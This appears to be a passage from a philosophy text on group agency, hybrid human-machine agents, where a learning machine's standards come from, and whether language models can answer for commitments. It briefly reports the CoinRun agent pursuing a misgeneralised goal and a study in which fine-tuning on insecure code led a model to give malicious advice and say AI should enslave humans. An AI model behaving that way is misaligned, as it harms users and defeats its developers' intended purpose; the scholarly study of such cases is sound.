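2. If we need to attribute a property to something in order to explain its behaviour, we have a provisional reason to think it really has that property.
3. So we have a provisional reason to think that these groups are agents.

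He points to economists who model firms as maximising profit, and to international relations theorists who treated the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a game. The second premise is the same reasoning that leads us to believe in electromagnetic fields.

Robots and AI systems can meet the same three conditions, and List describes group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence that runs on social rather than electronic hardware. He also notes that a company is made up of people, whereas people usually only design and deploy an AI system. A combined system would be partly biological and partly electronic, and List's conditions do not exclude this mixture.

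But the parallel doesn't make it easier to show that the traveller and her software form an agent. If the software is an agent by itself, we can explain the booking by saying that she wanted a trip and it wanted a low fare. Adding a third agent, the pair, explains nothing more. By List's own test, someone who thinks the pair is an agent has to find something it does that we can't understand by looking at the traveller and the software separately.

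### Two doctors and a machine

The best-known candidate for such behaviour comes from voting. Suppose a hospital has a committee of two doctors and a diagnostic machine. The committee should recommend surgery only if the shadow on a patient's scan is cancer (p) and the patient is strong enough for an operation (q).

| | p: it is cancer | q: the patient is strong enough | p and q: operate |
|---|---|---|---|
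| Doctor A | yes | yes | yes |
| Doctor B | yes | no | no |
| Machine | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority view is inconsistent even though each member's views are consistent. The committee accepts that the patient has cancer and that he is strong enough for the operation, but rejects the operation that follows from these two judgements. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* gives a version with three judges who must grant a new trial if there was either inadmissible evidence or a forced confession. One judge finds only the first, another finds only the second, and the third finds neither. Most of the judges therefore favour a new trial, although most reject each ground for it.

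The committee can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the operation. It will then recommend against surgery, but it won't be able to tell the patient why, because most members think he has cancer and most think he is strong enough for surgery. Or it can vote on those two questions and draw its conclusion from the results. It will then recommend surgery, although only Doctor A supports it.

Under this second procedure, we can't work out the committee's judgement about surgery from its members' judgements about surgery. We need to know what they think about the reasons. Suppose the machine changes its answer about the patient's strength and now answers no to both questions. It still rejects the operation, so no member's view on surgery has changed. But the committee now rejects q, and therefore the operation.

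A group can even adopt a view that all its members reject. This would happen if the committee added a third condition for surgery, that the surgeon can reach the tumour, and Doctor B and the machine accepted it while Doctor A didn't. With the other votes as they were in the table, each condition would get two votes out of three. The committee would recommend surgery, although every member would think it a mistake.

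List and Pettit proved that no voting rule that settles each question separately can guarantee consistent results while meeting some modest demands, such as giving every member an equal say. If a group drops that demand, it can stay consistent by adopting one member's views on everything. A committee that always followed the machine would be consistent as long as the machine was, but it would have no judgement apart from the machine's.

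List and Pettit conclude that a rational group has to form views that do more than simply reflect those of its members. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, quotes their claim that such a group "has to develop a mind of its own", and thinks they reach this conclusion too quickly. A failed vote may show only that the members have failed to form a group view. They can change the rule, relax one of its conditions, or accept a result that most of them dislike. Individuals do all of these things, so she sees no need for a further agent.

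Spiegel also objects to the argument from explanation. The laws of thermodynamics let us describe a gas without following each particle, but she points out that we can reduce them to laws about the particles. Talk about group agents may be convenient in the same way. This comparison doesn't quite support her conclusion, because a gas really has a temperature even if the motion of its particles explains it. Likewise, a committee could really have a judgement even if its procedure and its members' votes explain it.

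Having such a judgement isn't enough for agency. A spreadsheet could apply the committee's rule to a column of votes and output "operate" without either the spreadsheet or the three voters as a group becoming an agent. To meet List and Pettit's conditions, the committee would also need goals and would have to act on its judgement. It would probably have to remember the judgement as well. If it accepted today that the patient has cancer, it should look into other treatments when he turns out to be too weak for surgery, and notice if next week's recommendation assumes that he is healthy.

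Treating the committee as an agent can also hide why it reached its official view. Suppose Doctor B is convinced surgery would kill the patient. She can prevent the surgery by voting that he doesn't have cancer, even though she believes he does. Only Doctor A then votes yes, so the committee's official view is that there is no cancer, which neither doctor believes. Someone who takes this view to be the committee's belief will look for medical evidence behind it, but the explanation is that Doctor B was trying to stop the surgery.

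A group's judgements *supervene* on its members' attitudes if the judgements can't change unless some member's attitude does. In the example where the machine's judgement of the patient's strength changed, the committee's recommendation changed although neither doctor had changed her views. Supervenience therefore holds only if the machine counts as a member of the committee rather than as equipment. Brouwer, Ferrario and Porello (2021), in *Hybrid collective intentionality*, argue that a collective's attitudes sometimes fail to supervene on those of its members, and that non-human factors help to determine them. That seems plausible, but it doesn't make the machine a partner, since a coin would have the same effect if the committee gave it a vote.

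### Functional hybrid collective agents

*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) offers a more direct argument that people and machines can form group agents. Its author calls them *functional hybrid collective agents* and proposes three criteria:

- *Goal alignment:* the parts of the system pursue a unified set of goals, and the machine's objectives reliably fit human values.
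- *Functional complementarity:* each part contributes something the other lacks, so that together they can do what neither could do alone.
- *Stable interactivity:* the connection between them lasts, and they keep adjusting to each other as conditions change.

None of these requires the machine to be conscious. The author contrasts such a system with stock-trading programs that share information but have no common goal, and so are several agents but not a group agent. He also contrasts it with a human body, which is an agent although its cells are not. In the hybrid case, the people remain agents and keep control over the system's goals.

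One of the paper's examples is a flood rescue by drones and human operators. The AI departs from its preset protocol to get people out first, and the operators contribute moral judgement. The author treats this flexibility as a sign of agency in the system as a whole. But if the drones' software chose to depart from the protocol and the operators approved, we can explain the decision by citing both. It isn't clear what a larger agent would add to that explanation.

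The first of two objections is *cognitive bloat*, the worry, familiar from the extended mind debate, that if anything useful counts as part of a thinking system, the system will take in much of the internet. A scholar who uses Google and Wikipedia while writing a paper would form one mind with servers she has never seen. The philosopher Robert Rupert made a similar complaint about phone books. He added that human memory has peculiarities that notebooks lack, such as the way old memories can interfere with new ones.

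In reply, the paper separates *instrumental* contributions, such as a calculator's, from *constitutive* ones. A component is constitutive only if it is inseparable from how the system processes information and the system can't do without it. The author also thinks that Rupert's comparison with notebooks loses its force when the component is an AI system that adapts to its user and changes her thinking in turn.

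This condition would exclude Wikipedia, but it might exclude nearly everything else too. A hospital can replace one diagnostic system with another, so neither is strictly inseparable from the team. A court can also replace its judges, yet they are certainly part of it. If we relax "inseparable" to mean "closely involved for as long as it is there", the search engine may be included again, at least for a scholar who uses it all day. The paper also describes constitutive contributions as taking part in the construction of meaning within shared norms. This is hard to reconcile with the author's own view that AI systems lack semantic understanding.

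The other objection is that machines lack practical reason, the human capacity to act on values, context and experience. Critics influenced by the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer hold that real understanding requires two experienced points of view to meet and change each other. They say a machine can calculate the risk that a defendant will reoffend but can't appreciate how much his remorse matters. On their view, a judge who uses the machine is using a tool, not forming one agent with it.

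The author replies that judges don't perceive remorse directly either, but infer it with the help of rules of thumb and unconscious biases. More importantly, he argues that people can act as a group without sharing each other's experience, provided they respond to each other reliably. His example is a radiologist who works with an AI system to find tumours. She learns when its confidence is misleading and what kinds of mistakes it makes, while it improves through feedback. Her practical reason then becomes part of what she contributes.

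This reply shows that the machine's lack of practical reason need not stop the two from working well together. But a shepherd and his dog also respond to each other reliably and improve with practice, and that doesn't make the pair an additional agent. If a group agent must be able to weigh its goals and correct its own judgements, the radiologist seems to be doing this for both of them.

### The criteria at work

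The Lisbon booking meets only one of the three criteria clearly. The traveller and the software have complementary abilities, since the software can compare hundreds of flights in seconds and the traveller knows what kind of journey she can stand. Their goals are not reliably aligned if the software has learned to choose flights mostly by price. One request followed by one purchase is hardly a stable interaction.

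Suppose she keeps using the software for five years. It learns that she hates night flights, and she learns that it takes "sensible" to mean "cheap" unless she says otherwise. By then the pair might meet all three criteria. But so might a traveller and a human travel agent who had known each other for five years, and nobody would say the two had become a third agent. The criteria seem to describe a good working relationship, which may or may not also be a group agent.

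A hospital team with a diagnostic system is a stronger case. The doctors want to treat patients well, and the system's objective of finding tumours serves that goal, though the two can conflict if the system flags growths that would never have harmed anyone. The system can read many scans quickly, and the doctors know the patients. If the team works with the system every day, the interaction is stable, although the doctors will do most of the adjusting if the system changes only when its manufacturer updates it.

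In its conclusion, however, *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* adds another requirement, *strong equivalence*. Continuous feedback in both directions must connect human and machine processes so closely that they become a single system. Producing results as good as a doctor's is only *weak equivalence* and doesn't count. Earlier, the author says diagnostic AI has only the weak kind, because it can't understand a patient's emotions or ethical dilemmas as a doctor can. So by his own standard, the radiologist and her system are not yet a functional hybrid collective agent, although they are his main example of how one could work.

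His reason also doesn't match his definition. He defines strong equivalence by how closely the system is connected to the doctor, but whether the system understands emotions depends on the system alone. If strong equivalence requires understanding, no present combination qualifies on his view of AI. If close feedback is enough, the radiologist and her system might qualify after all, but so might a musician and a responsive electronic instrument.

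A hospital team may well be a group agent because it meets every week, keeps records, sticks to its earlier judgements unless it finds reason to revise them, and arranges treatment based on its decisions. These habits satisfy List and Pettit's conditions reasonably well, but a team without any AI has them too. If the diagnostic system broke down, the team would be slower and might miss some tumours, but it would still be the same team with the same patients and commitments. The system could go on labelling scans if the doctors left, but there would be no team to decide what to do about them.

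## Whether a learning machine's standards come from its designer

A toaster malfunctions when it leaves the bread cold but not when it fails to tell the time, presumably because its standards come from its makers, who built it to toast bread. If the same is true of the traveller's booking software, a bad booking is one that falls short of what the designers built the software to do. But training determined most of what the software does, and its designers may never have thought about stopovers.

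### What a toaster is for

On one view, an artefact's function is whatever its designer meant it to do. This explains how an inventor's first toaster can be faulty even if it never toasts anything. The view works less well for pipe cleaners. People first made them to clean tobacco pipes, but shops now sell them in bright colours to children for making toy animals. A glittery purple one that cleans pipes badly hardly seems defective.

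A rival view, the *selected-effects theory*, bases function on history. If selection preserved a part of an organism because of something it does, doing that is its function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so only the pumping explains why we have hearts. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes the theory as a mainstream account of biological function. Ruth Millikan and others have used the same idea to explain how a thought can be correct or mistaken. The theory also implies that pipe cleaners are partly for making toy animals, since manufacturers keep making the purple ones because children use them that way.

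A thing can persist because of its effects without having a function. Butlin mentions a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, though nobody would say that the leak's function is to poison people. The philosopher Nicholas Shea therefore names the processes that can give a thing a function, chiefly natural selection and learning from feedback. If he is right, a machine can acquire functions during training.

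Some philosophers doubt that any standard applies to the toaster itself. For Joseph Raz and Jonathan Dancy, norms give reasons for action, and a toaster has no reasons. "The toaster ought to toast" could then only describe what we expect or what its designer should have done. *How Norms In Technology Ought To Be Interpreted* (Vaesen, 2006) argues against both readings. You expect a dropped pen to fall, but if it floated you wouldn't conclude that it was a bad pen. If you find that you left your car's lights on and the battery is nearly flat, you expect the car not to start, although it still ought to. Such judgements aren't always about the designer either. An old car that won't start is a poor means of transport, but its designer did nothing wrong, because nobody can design a car that never wears out.

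Vaesen treats these standards as conditional. If a machine is to count as an adding machine, it ought to produce eleven when someone enters seven and four. He offers this as a way of interpreting machines, close to Dennett's, that doesn't depend on norms existing apart from our interpretations.

The standards a machine should meet depend on its role. A calculating machine could also count as a paperweight, in which case it ought to be heavy and its sums don't matter. Vaesen thinks we can find out a device's role by learning its designer's purposes or by studying the device. So a car's designer may have determined the standard for the car, even if that standard applies to the car and not to the designer's conduct. But some standards have other sources. Vaesen notes that a car has to be safe and clean before anyone can market it, and lawmakers help decide what counts as clean.

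### The tracing argument

The claim that a machine's standards come from its designer rests on a short argument:

1. The standards for a machine's behaviour are those of its purpose.
2. People gave the machine its purpose.
3. So the standards for its behaviour come from those people.

Popa argues in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that an AI system's goals come from the people who designed and approved it, whereas an animal's goals of survival and reproduction come from its biology. She accepts that some AI systems pursue goals without direct supervision, and she grants them a minimal kind of agency. Such a system may set further goals, but Popa regards these as sub-goals that help it do what people built it for.

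Popa's main example is an app that uses machine learning to monitor mental health. When the signs are ambiguous, it overestimates the risk that the user will harm herself and advises her accordingly. Nobody wrote a rule for this user, but the caution makes sense if the designers wanted the app to encourage people to seek help. If the app wrongly concludes that the user is better and recommends nothing, and she falls ill again, Popa says it has failed at its task of monitoring her health and needs better programming or training. We can say this by comparing what the app did with what it was for, without understanding its calculations. Popa considers this a major advantage, since the calculations are often too opaque for anyone to find the step that went wrong.

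Another of her examples counts against the first premise. A toy robot learns to run around the flat, collides with a child and injures her. Popa says that the robot may have acted in line with its goal of entertaining the child but broke a norm of safety. She therefore adds the condition that a machine should not undermine a background of other norms and values. But these don't have to come from the designer. If the toymaker cared only about fun, the robot would still be a bad, dangerous toy. So some standards for a machine's behaviour don't come from its purpose.

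Popa could answer that the background norms are human too. That seems right, but then the conclusion is only that the machine's standards are somebody's, not necessarily the designer's.

The second premise gets some support from an argument that Lynne Rudder Baker published in 1981. If machines can't form intentions, it is hard to see how they could give themselves purposes, so any purpose they have must come from elsewhere. Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, sets out her argument roughly as follows:

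1. An agent must be able to form intentions.
2. Forming intentions requires an irreducible first-person perspective.
3. Machines can't have such a perspective.
4. So machines can't be agents.

Baker's own third premise was only that machines lack this perspective. Berkich strengthens it because Baker wanted to show that computers can't act, not merely that none do yet. He compares the issue to that of original and derived intentionality. If Baker is right, a machine's agency is at most derived from its designer's, even when its behaviour surprises the designer.

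For the second premise, Baker follows Hector-Neri Castañeda, who held that to intend something is to think "I shall do it" and endorse that thought. She argues that no description can replace the word "I". Oedipus, for example, could demand that someone find the killer of Laius because he didn't realise that he was the killer himself. For the third premise, she argues that a machine has only pieces of information and rules for transforming them. However much information it had about itself, nothing would force it to go from "this machine is about to book a flight" to "I am about to book a flight".

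Berkich replies that the second premise is too demanding even for people. A caveman who had to think "I shall climb this tree" before climbing it would probably be killed by the tiger behind him. Davidson's account of acting with an intention doesn't explicitly require the thought "I". Baker herself later described a rudimentary first-person perspective that infants and animals have. A dog wants a bone, knows where it is, and digs there. It reasons from its own point of view without any concept of itself.

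Berkich also thinks Baker's picture of programming was too simple. It fits a wind-up toy car that steers by the notches in a plastic disk, since whoever cuts the notches determines the route. But a machine with sensors can gather information its programmers never had, and a machine that learns is more like a toy car that recuts its own disk after hitting an obstacle. The Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity got their destinations from mission control, but they mapped the ground in front of them and worked out their own routes. Berkich calls this intention-formation "of the crudest sort" and admits that someone would still have to show that computers can have beliefs and desires.

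The rovers are a good answer to the claim that a machine has only the information its programmers supplied, but they don't show that a machine can have a purpose its programmers didn't supply. Popa could call every route a sub-goal, because mission control chose the rover's destination. Learning would threaten the tracing argument only if it also supplied the destination.

### Goals acquired through learning

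Butlin argues that some kinds of learning give a system goals. He distinguishes a goal from a function, since a heart has a function but isn't pursuing anything. He asks what makes it right to evaluate a whole system's behaviour by how well it serves a goal, and doesn't claim that a trained system has a goal in mind as a person does.

He compares two well-known systems. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories by supervised learning. For each picture, it assigned a probability to every category and then received the correct label. The training method adjusted the network to make that label more likely. Its answer had no effect on which picture came next. DQN, from 2015, learned to play Atari video games by reinforcement learning. It received the image on the screen, chose a joystick action and observed the change in the score. Nobody told it which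 action was correct, but its action affected what it saw next.

In a game like this, a move that earns nothing now may make a high score possible later. DQN learned such moves by a method called Q-learning. The system keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in situation s. After each action, it adjusts that estimate in the direction of this difference:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

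R is the immediate reward, s′ is the new situation, and a′ is the action that looks best there. γ, normally below 1, gives later rewards less weight.

Suppose booking software learns this way, with γ set to 0.9, every estimate starting at 0, and each adjustment covering half the difference. The software opens a fare calendar, which earns nothing, and then picks a cheap flight, which earns 10 and ends the task. The estimate for picking the flight rises from 0 to 5. The next time the software opens the calendar, the difference is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the estimate for opening it rises to 2.25. That estimate will rise further with practice, although opening the calendar itself never earns anything.

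Butlin calls this *instrumental* behaviour. The software now opens the calendar because of what doing so has led to in the past. On his account, a system is an agent and has goals if it learned to respond selectively to its inputs through a process that takes account of how its actions affect what follows. AlexNet's training couldn't take account of this, so AlexNet has the function of classifying pictures but no goal. Berkich's rovers may not qualify either, since planning a route isn't the same as learning from the results of earlier routes.

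On this account, a language model that has only learned to predict the next word has no goals, because its predictions in training did not affect what it had to predict next. This holds even if people later use it to write long texts by feeding its output back in as input. A system that learned by reinforcement keeps its goals after its designers switch the learning off, because its behaviour still has the right kind of history. But a second system that learned by supervised learning to copy every choice of the first has no goals.

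A booking program trained to copy another might buy the same ticket as the original in every possible situation, but on Butlin's account only the original would have the goal of finding a cheap flight. Butlin accepts this result, although Ward and colleagues' behavioural test could not distinguish the two programs and a follower of Dennett would see no reason to treat them differently. The original's training responded to the results of its actions, whereas for the copy, the links between actions and results only explain where its training data came from. That seems a fair distinction if we are asking where a program's standards come from, but it is much less useful for predicting which ticket the program will buy next.

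Even so, Butlin's account does not refute the tracing argument. He says a reinforcement learner's goal is to get more reward over a whole episode, and the designer usually decides what earns a reward. He also points out that learning itself gets its function from either natural selection or design. One could agree with him about which systems have goals and still trace each of those goals back to a person.

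### The standards that CoinRun's player met and missed

The CoinRun experiment, which Lauro Langosco and co-authors published in 2022, makes it harder to maintain that a learning machine's standards come from its designer. The system ran past the coin when it was moved, even though it had been rewarded for reaching the coin, as its designers intended. In training the coin was always at the end of the level, so running to the end earned the reward just as well.

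The system failed to serve its designers' purpose. It also failed by the standard of the reward, because reaching an empty wall earned nothing. But a system can meet one of these standards and fail the other. If the designers of the booking software wanted sensible trips but rewarded low prices because prices are easy to measure, the Lisbon ticket may have earned a high reward even though it served their purpose badly.

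The selected-effects theory also seems to count the CoinRun case as a failure. The habit of running to the right survived training because it led to a reward, and it did so because the coin was there. On this view the habit is for getting coins, and it misfired when the coin moved, much as a frog misfires when it snaps at a small pellet instead of a fly. A critic can object that the habit took the player to the end of the level exactly as often as to the coin, so the training history doesn't settle which of the two it was for. I think there is a good answer to this, which is that if the coins had been somewhere else during training, running to the end would have earned nothing and the habit would have died out.

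The remaining possible standard is the learned goal, which seems to have been to reach the end of the level. By that standard the system succeeded completely. But perhaps the learned goal only describes what the system tends to do and isn't a standard, just as a ball that rolls to the bottom of a hill hasn't succeeded at anything.

A standard must be possible to fall short of. Suppose the level stops as soon as the player touches a coin, and the system bumps into one by accident halfway along. The designers would call this a success, but by the learned goal it is a failure because the player never reached the end. Calling it a failure is at least coherent, and Dennett would take it seriously if "it is trying to reach the end" predicted the system's jumps and detours. Butlin's account gives it less support, because by his criterion the system does have a goal, but that goal is getting more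 reward, not reaching the end.

The system's history suggests that its behaviour was for getting coins, but its behaviour in the new levels is easier to predict if we assume that it was trying to reach the end. Neither answer seems simply wrong, since the first is about what the behaviour was for and the second is about which assumed goal helps us predict it.

Popa could reply that reaching the end was a sub-goal of collecting the coin. That was true during training, when the coin was at the end, but the designers' goal doesn't explain why the system later ran past the coin. Similarly, someone who goes to a shop for milk has a sub-goal of reaching the shop, but if she keeps walking there after a neighbour gives her milk, getting milk no longer explains where she is going. The designers gave the system the purpose of collecting coins, but nobody gave it the goal of reaching the end.

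With language models, it can be harder even to name the goal. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on thousands of examples in which an assistant supplied code with security holes and didn't mention them. Afterwards, the model sometimes gave malicious advice in reply to questions unrelated to code, and said that AI should enslave human beings. The effect largely disappeared when the requests in the examples explained that the insecure code was for a computer security class. Nobody had specified the malicious advice. This training was supervised, so by Butlin's criterion it couldn't by itself have given the model a new goal. Still, the answers were clearly bad by the standards for a helpful assistant, which came from the company that built the model, not from the researchers who retrained it.

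### The intentionality gap

Redaelli, who had earlier applied Verbeek's idea of composite intentionality to AI, thinks such systems need a new concept. *Intentionality gap and preter-intentionality in generative artificial intelligence* (Redaelli, 2025) uses *intentionality gap* for the growing difficulty of tracing the intentionality of AI systems back to what their developers and users intended. He links this gap to the growing difficulty of assigning responsibility for what systems do as they become more autonomous, and of reconstructing how they reached a result as the field moves away from older kinds of AI. He describes the behaviour of generative AI as *preter-intentional*, from the Latin for "beyond", because it incorporates human intentionality but also goes beyond it.

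The main opponent in Redaelli's *Dall’intenzionalità alla preterintenzionalità* (2024) is the philosopher Deborah Johnson, who argues that a computer system that learns still learns in the way people programmed it to. In her view, if its designers and users can't foresee the results, that only shows that they are doing something risky and should be more careful. Redaelli answers that programmers often want unpredictability. For example, one type of image generator trains two networks against each other. Programmers can't know what pictures will result, and they choose this method because they want original ones. Redaelli concludes that the gap between what people intend and what the system produces isn't just carelessness or an unlucky side effect.

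This answers the charge of carelessness well, but it does little to weaken the tracing argument. Someone who shuffles a pack of cards wants an order she can't predict. She doesn't intend the particular order she gets, but the shuffle does what she wanted. The programmers who wanted original pictures are in a similar position. In CoinRun, by contrast, nobody wanted a surprise. Redaelli denies that preter-intentionality is merely an unintended consequence, which makes it unclear whether the run past the coin would count as preter-intentional. His concept seems to fit best where tracing works fairly well.

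Some of the trouble comes from the word "intentionality". Redaelli notes that writers on technology have used it to mean a device's functioning, its directedness and even an intention to act. Johnson uses it in the first sense, to mean a system's capacity to turn inputs into outputs, and denies that computers have any intention to act. Someone can therefore accept that a machine has "intentionality" in her sense without accepting that it has any purpose.

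Mykhailov's *Philosophical Inquiry into Computer Intentionality* (2023) starts from a similar difficulty, that machine learning blurs the causal link between programmers and the computer's behaviour. It introduces the notion of *computer intentionality* to help with *value sensitive design*, an approach in which engineers explicitly consider the values of the people involved. The aim is a way to evaluate a learning system when its designers' choices no longer straightforwardly determine its behaviour.

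It seems sensible to examine the system itself in such cases, since reading the designers' plans would never have revealed that the CoinRun player was heading for the wall. But the designers' choices still caused the behaviour, even if the causal link is blurred. They put every coin in the same place, which in hindsight clearly led to the behaviour, though they did not foresee it. Whether a machine has standards of its own can't depend only on how well its makers can predict it, or a worn lock that opens unpredictably would have them too.

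### Standards that belong to a community

Pencolé (2021), in *Automation*, rejects a different part of the argument: the assumption that when people hand a moral decision to an automatic system, its moral content is at most that of the original designer. Following Hegel and Jürgen Habermas, he argues that a community's norms may remain only wishes until an institution puts them into practice. People may not know what a norm requires in a complicated case, may not want to comply, or may lack the means. A legal system relieves them of part of this burden, and Pencolé thinks a technical system can do the same.

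Wikipedia is one of his examples. Its users want articles that are neutral and open to everyone to edit, but few would spend their free time checking for vandalism, so bots detect and repair much of it. Bots also deal with broken links and possible copyright violations. The community can discuss and redefine any bot, and an individual editor can quickly interrupt some of them by putting a label in an article. If a programmer wrote a bot to delete honest edits he disliked, it would do what he intended but still be a bad bot by Wikipedia's standards.

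The file-sharing system BitTorrent is a more mixed case. Its designer, Bram Cohen, wanted to reward people who upload files and discourage those who only download, without shutting out people with slow connections. Some communities that used it went further by keeping count of what each member contributed, blocking members who didn't do their share, and having users judge the quality and safety of new files. A tracker that let freeloaders through might satisfy Cohen's protocol but still fail by the rules of the community running it.

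These are not learning machines, so they can't show that training creates new standards, only that the purpose that matters may belong to someone other than the designer. Pencolé adds that a technical system puts a community's norms into practice only as long as the community can recognise its norms in the system and keep some control over it. Otherwise the system takes decisions away from people, like an oppressive law. Wikipedia's editors can stop a bot by typing a few letters, but the traveller had no comparable way to stop her software before it paid for the night flight.

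### Cause, purpose and justification

Tracing a machine's behaviour back to its designer gives different results depending on whether one is looking for a cause, a purpose or a justification.

*Causal tracing* means finding whose actions caused the behaviour. This is possible even for CoinRun, because people wrote the training method and positioned the coins. If this is what Johnson means when she says that a machine learns as people programmed it to learn, she is right. But a cause isn't necessarily the source of a standard. Parents and teachers cause much of what a child grows up to do, but we don't judge the adult's conduct to be good just because it would have pleased them.

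*Purposive tracing* means identifying whose purpose the behaviour serves. It works for the caution of the mental health app, the routes of the Mars rovers, and the unpredictable pictures that a programmer hoped to get, but not for the run past the coin, which served nobody's purpose. We can still judge that run by the designers' purpose and call it a failure, so Popa is right that people determine what such a machine is for. But they may not have determined what it learned to pursue, so the second premise of the tracing argument is true of the machine's intended purpose but can be false of its learned goal.

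*Justificatory tracing* asks why we should judge the behaviour by one standard rather than another. The designer has no special authority over that question. Suppose the company behind the booking software rewarded it for earning commission, and the night flight paid the most. The company's choices caused the purchase, which served the company's purpose perfectly. It was still a bad booking for the traveller, who had asked for a sensible flight and never agreed to maximise anyone's commission. Her standard is relevant because of her request, and it would be just as relevant if the designers had never thought about travellers' comfort.

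Similarly, one reason to judge the toy robot by its safety is that it ran into the child and injured her, although she didn't design it or ask it to do anything. In both cases, the reason for the standard comes from people other than the designer. A learned goal can't replace such a reason. The best explanation of why the CoinRun system ignored the coin may be that it was heading for the wall, but that gives nobody a reason to count the run as a success.

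## Whether a combined system can be answerable to norms

When researchers moved the coin in the video game CoinRun and the trained agent ran past it, they had good grounds for calling this a failure, but it would have been odd to demand an explanation from the agent. Judging whether something meets a standard requires much less of it than holding it answerable to that standard. A combined system includes at least one person whom others can ask to explain her actions. This might make the whole system answerable, or it might only make her answerable for her part.

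### Conforming, being assessable and being answerable

A leaf that blows past a school at 5 kilometres an hour *conforms* to the speed limit, although the limit doesn't apply to leaves. A car's speed limiter is *assessable* by the limit, because one that lets the car do 60 in a 30 zone is a bad limiter. The driver is *answerable* to the limit, because a police officer can ask her why she was doing 60, and she can justify it (her passenger was bleeding badly), admit she was wrong, or offer a poor excuse. A machine that never broke a speed limit would conform better than any driver but still wouldn't be answerable.

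The American philosopher Robert Brandom based a theory of language on answerability. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he treats an assertion as a commitment. Someone who says "the flight is direct" commits herself to what follows from it, such as that there is no stopover, and others may ask how she knows. If she has no good answer, she isn't entitled to the claim and should take it back. Acting on purpose is also a commitment. If she books the flight for a friend, the friend can ask why she chose that one.

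Brandom contrasts speakers with a parrot trained to squawk "that's red" at red things. The parrot may be as accurate as a person, but it doesn't treat "that's red" as ruling out "that's green", so it hasn't claimed anything. Language models are harder to dismiss because they will say that a direct flight has no stopover, and they give reasons when asked. The dispute is about whether producing the right reasons on demand amounts to being committed to anything.

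### The answerability gap

In *Dynamic Derived Intentionality in Large Language Models*, Tortoreto (2026) grants that these models do more than words on a page, since they produce new sentences that fit the context. But Tortoreto argues that their intentionality is still derived, because they lack the standing of someone who can be held answerable for commitments. Tortoreto calls this lack the *answerability gap* and says that it has nothing to do with consciousness or biology.

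Tortoreto compares language models with people's implicit beliefs, which are also opaque and learned statistically. Suppose a manager has never noticed that she trusts applicants who share her accent more than others. When a colleague points this out, she has to defend the attitude or try to get rid of it. A model might have picked up the same bias from its training text, but on Tortoreto's view the model is not answerable for it. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely, only calibrates the model to other people's norms.

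Krzanowski, in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, agrees that consciousness wouldn't be enough. In his thought experiment, someone copies hieroglyphs she can't read. She is conscious and has a goal, but that doesn't make the signs mean anything to her.

Keshet reaches a similar conclusion to Tortoreto's by a different route:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that takes on commitments.
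2. Taking on commitments requires original intentionality and the capacity to regard one's actions as one's own.
3. Language models have neither.
4. So they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Keshet also assumes that this kind of agency is the same as free will, so he thinks random variation in a model's answers doesn't make it free. His example of a commitment is a promise. Someone who intends to keep a promise can later recognise that she broke it. A language model may write that people ought to keep their promises and then justify breaking one in another conversation. Keshet says the model can't reconcile the two answers or treat either as authoritative.

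People contradict themselves too, so a contradiction alone proves little. The response after someone points it out matters more. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad (2026) tried something like this with a language model. Muhammad treated the model's opening position as a set of commitments, then stipulated a finding that clashed with one of its premises. The model stayed coherent and could talk about revising its view, but Muhammad found that it did not "cleanly own withdrawals". The probe was small, and the result depends on how one reads the answers.

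It does suggest a more practical test, which is whether a withdrawal has any later effect. Suppose the traveller complains about the night flight and her software apologises. If it books another night flight for her next trip, the apology had no effect. If it stops booking night flights unless there is a good reason to, it at least behaves as if it had taken something back. Keshet would still deny that it had, because he thinks that requires original intentionality, which the software lacks.

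Keshet supports his third premise partly by describing how the models learn. He says that they learn to predict human text and that sampling happens only after training. This leaves out the reinforcement learning that developers now commonly add, during which a model samples its own answers. By Butlin's criterion, such training could give the model goals. It could have goals without having commitments, as a dog can, but because of the omission Keshet's argument has to rest mostly on Searle's.

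Keshet holds that a system must have original intentionality before it can be answerable. Tortoreto equates original intentionality with the standing of an answerable subject, so one can't first check whether a machine's states are really about Lisbon and then ask whether it can answer for them. Tortoreto doesn't need Searle's argument, and allows that a system with a very different architecture could come to have this standing.

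### List's case for responsible machines

List is more optimistic about what engineers could build. He proposes three conditions that an entity must meet to be fit to be held responsible:

- *moral agency*, the capacity to judge its own choices right or wrong and to respond appropriately to those judgements;
- *knowledge*, or reasonable access to the information it needs for such judgements;
- *control* over which option it takes.

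List thinks some companies already meet them. A company may have an ethics committee and a compliance department, and outsiders can challenge what it does by giving it moral reasons. List borrows Pettit's word *conversable* for such entities. He thinks it doesn't matter if a company is conversable only because its employees are, as long as the company as a whole responds to reasons. Electronics might also enable a system to respond to reasons, as employees do for a company. He did not claim in 2021 that any truly conversable AI system existed.

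A different objection is that responding isn't enough. *Attributionist Group Agent Responsibility* (Piovarchy 2023) discusses Christopher Thompson's argument that we want wrongdoers to care about the people they hurt. Thompson thinks a group can believe it broke a rule, and can apologise, but can't have a person as the object of its attitudes. If this counts against companies, it presumably counts against machines too. One answer is that caring may consist in what an agent pays attention to and makes sacrifices for. A company that accepts lower profits to buy safety equipment would then care about its workers.

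List describes two ways of building moral agency into a machine. Engineers could program moral constraints directly. This makes the machine easier to verify, but moral rules are very hard to write down. Or they could train it on examples, such as thousands of traffic situations labelled with the morally desirable response. This may capture human judgement better, but the machine is harder to check in advance. Neither method obviously produces what List's first condition requires. A car that has learned to brake for children conforms to a norm, and we can assess it by that norm, but it may have no way of responding to a passenger who argues that it braked too late.

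List also mentions a proposal for an "ethical black box", which would record a robot's sensor readings and internal states. Like an aeroplane's flight recorder, it would help investigators find out what caused an accident, but it wouldn't make the machine carrying it answerable.

### Storrs-Fox on mixed groups

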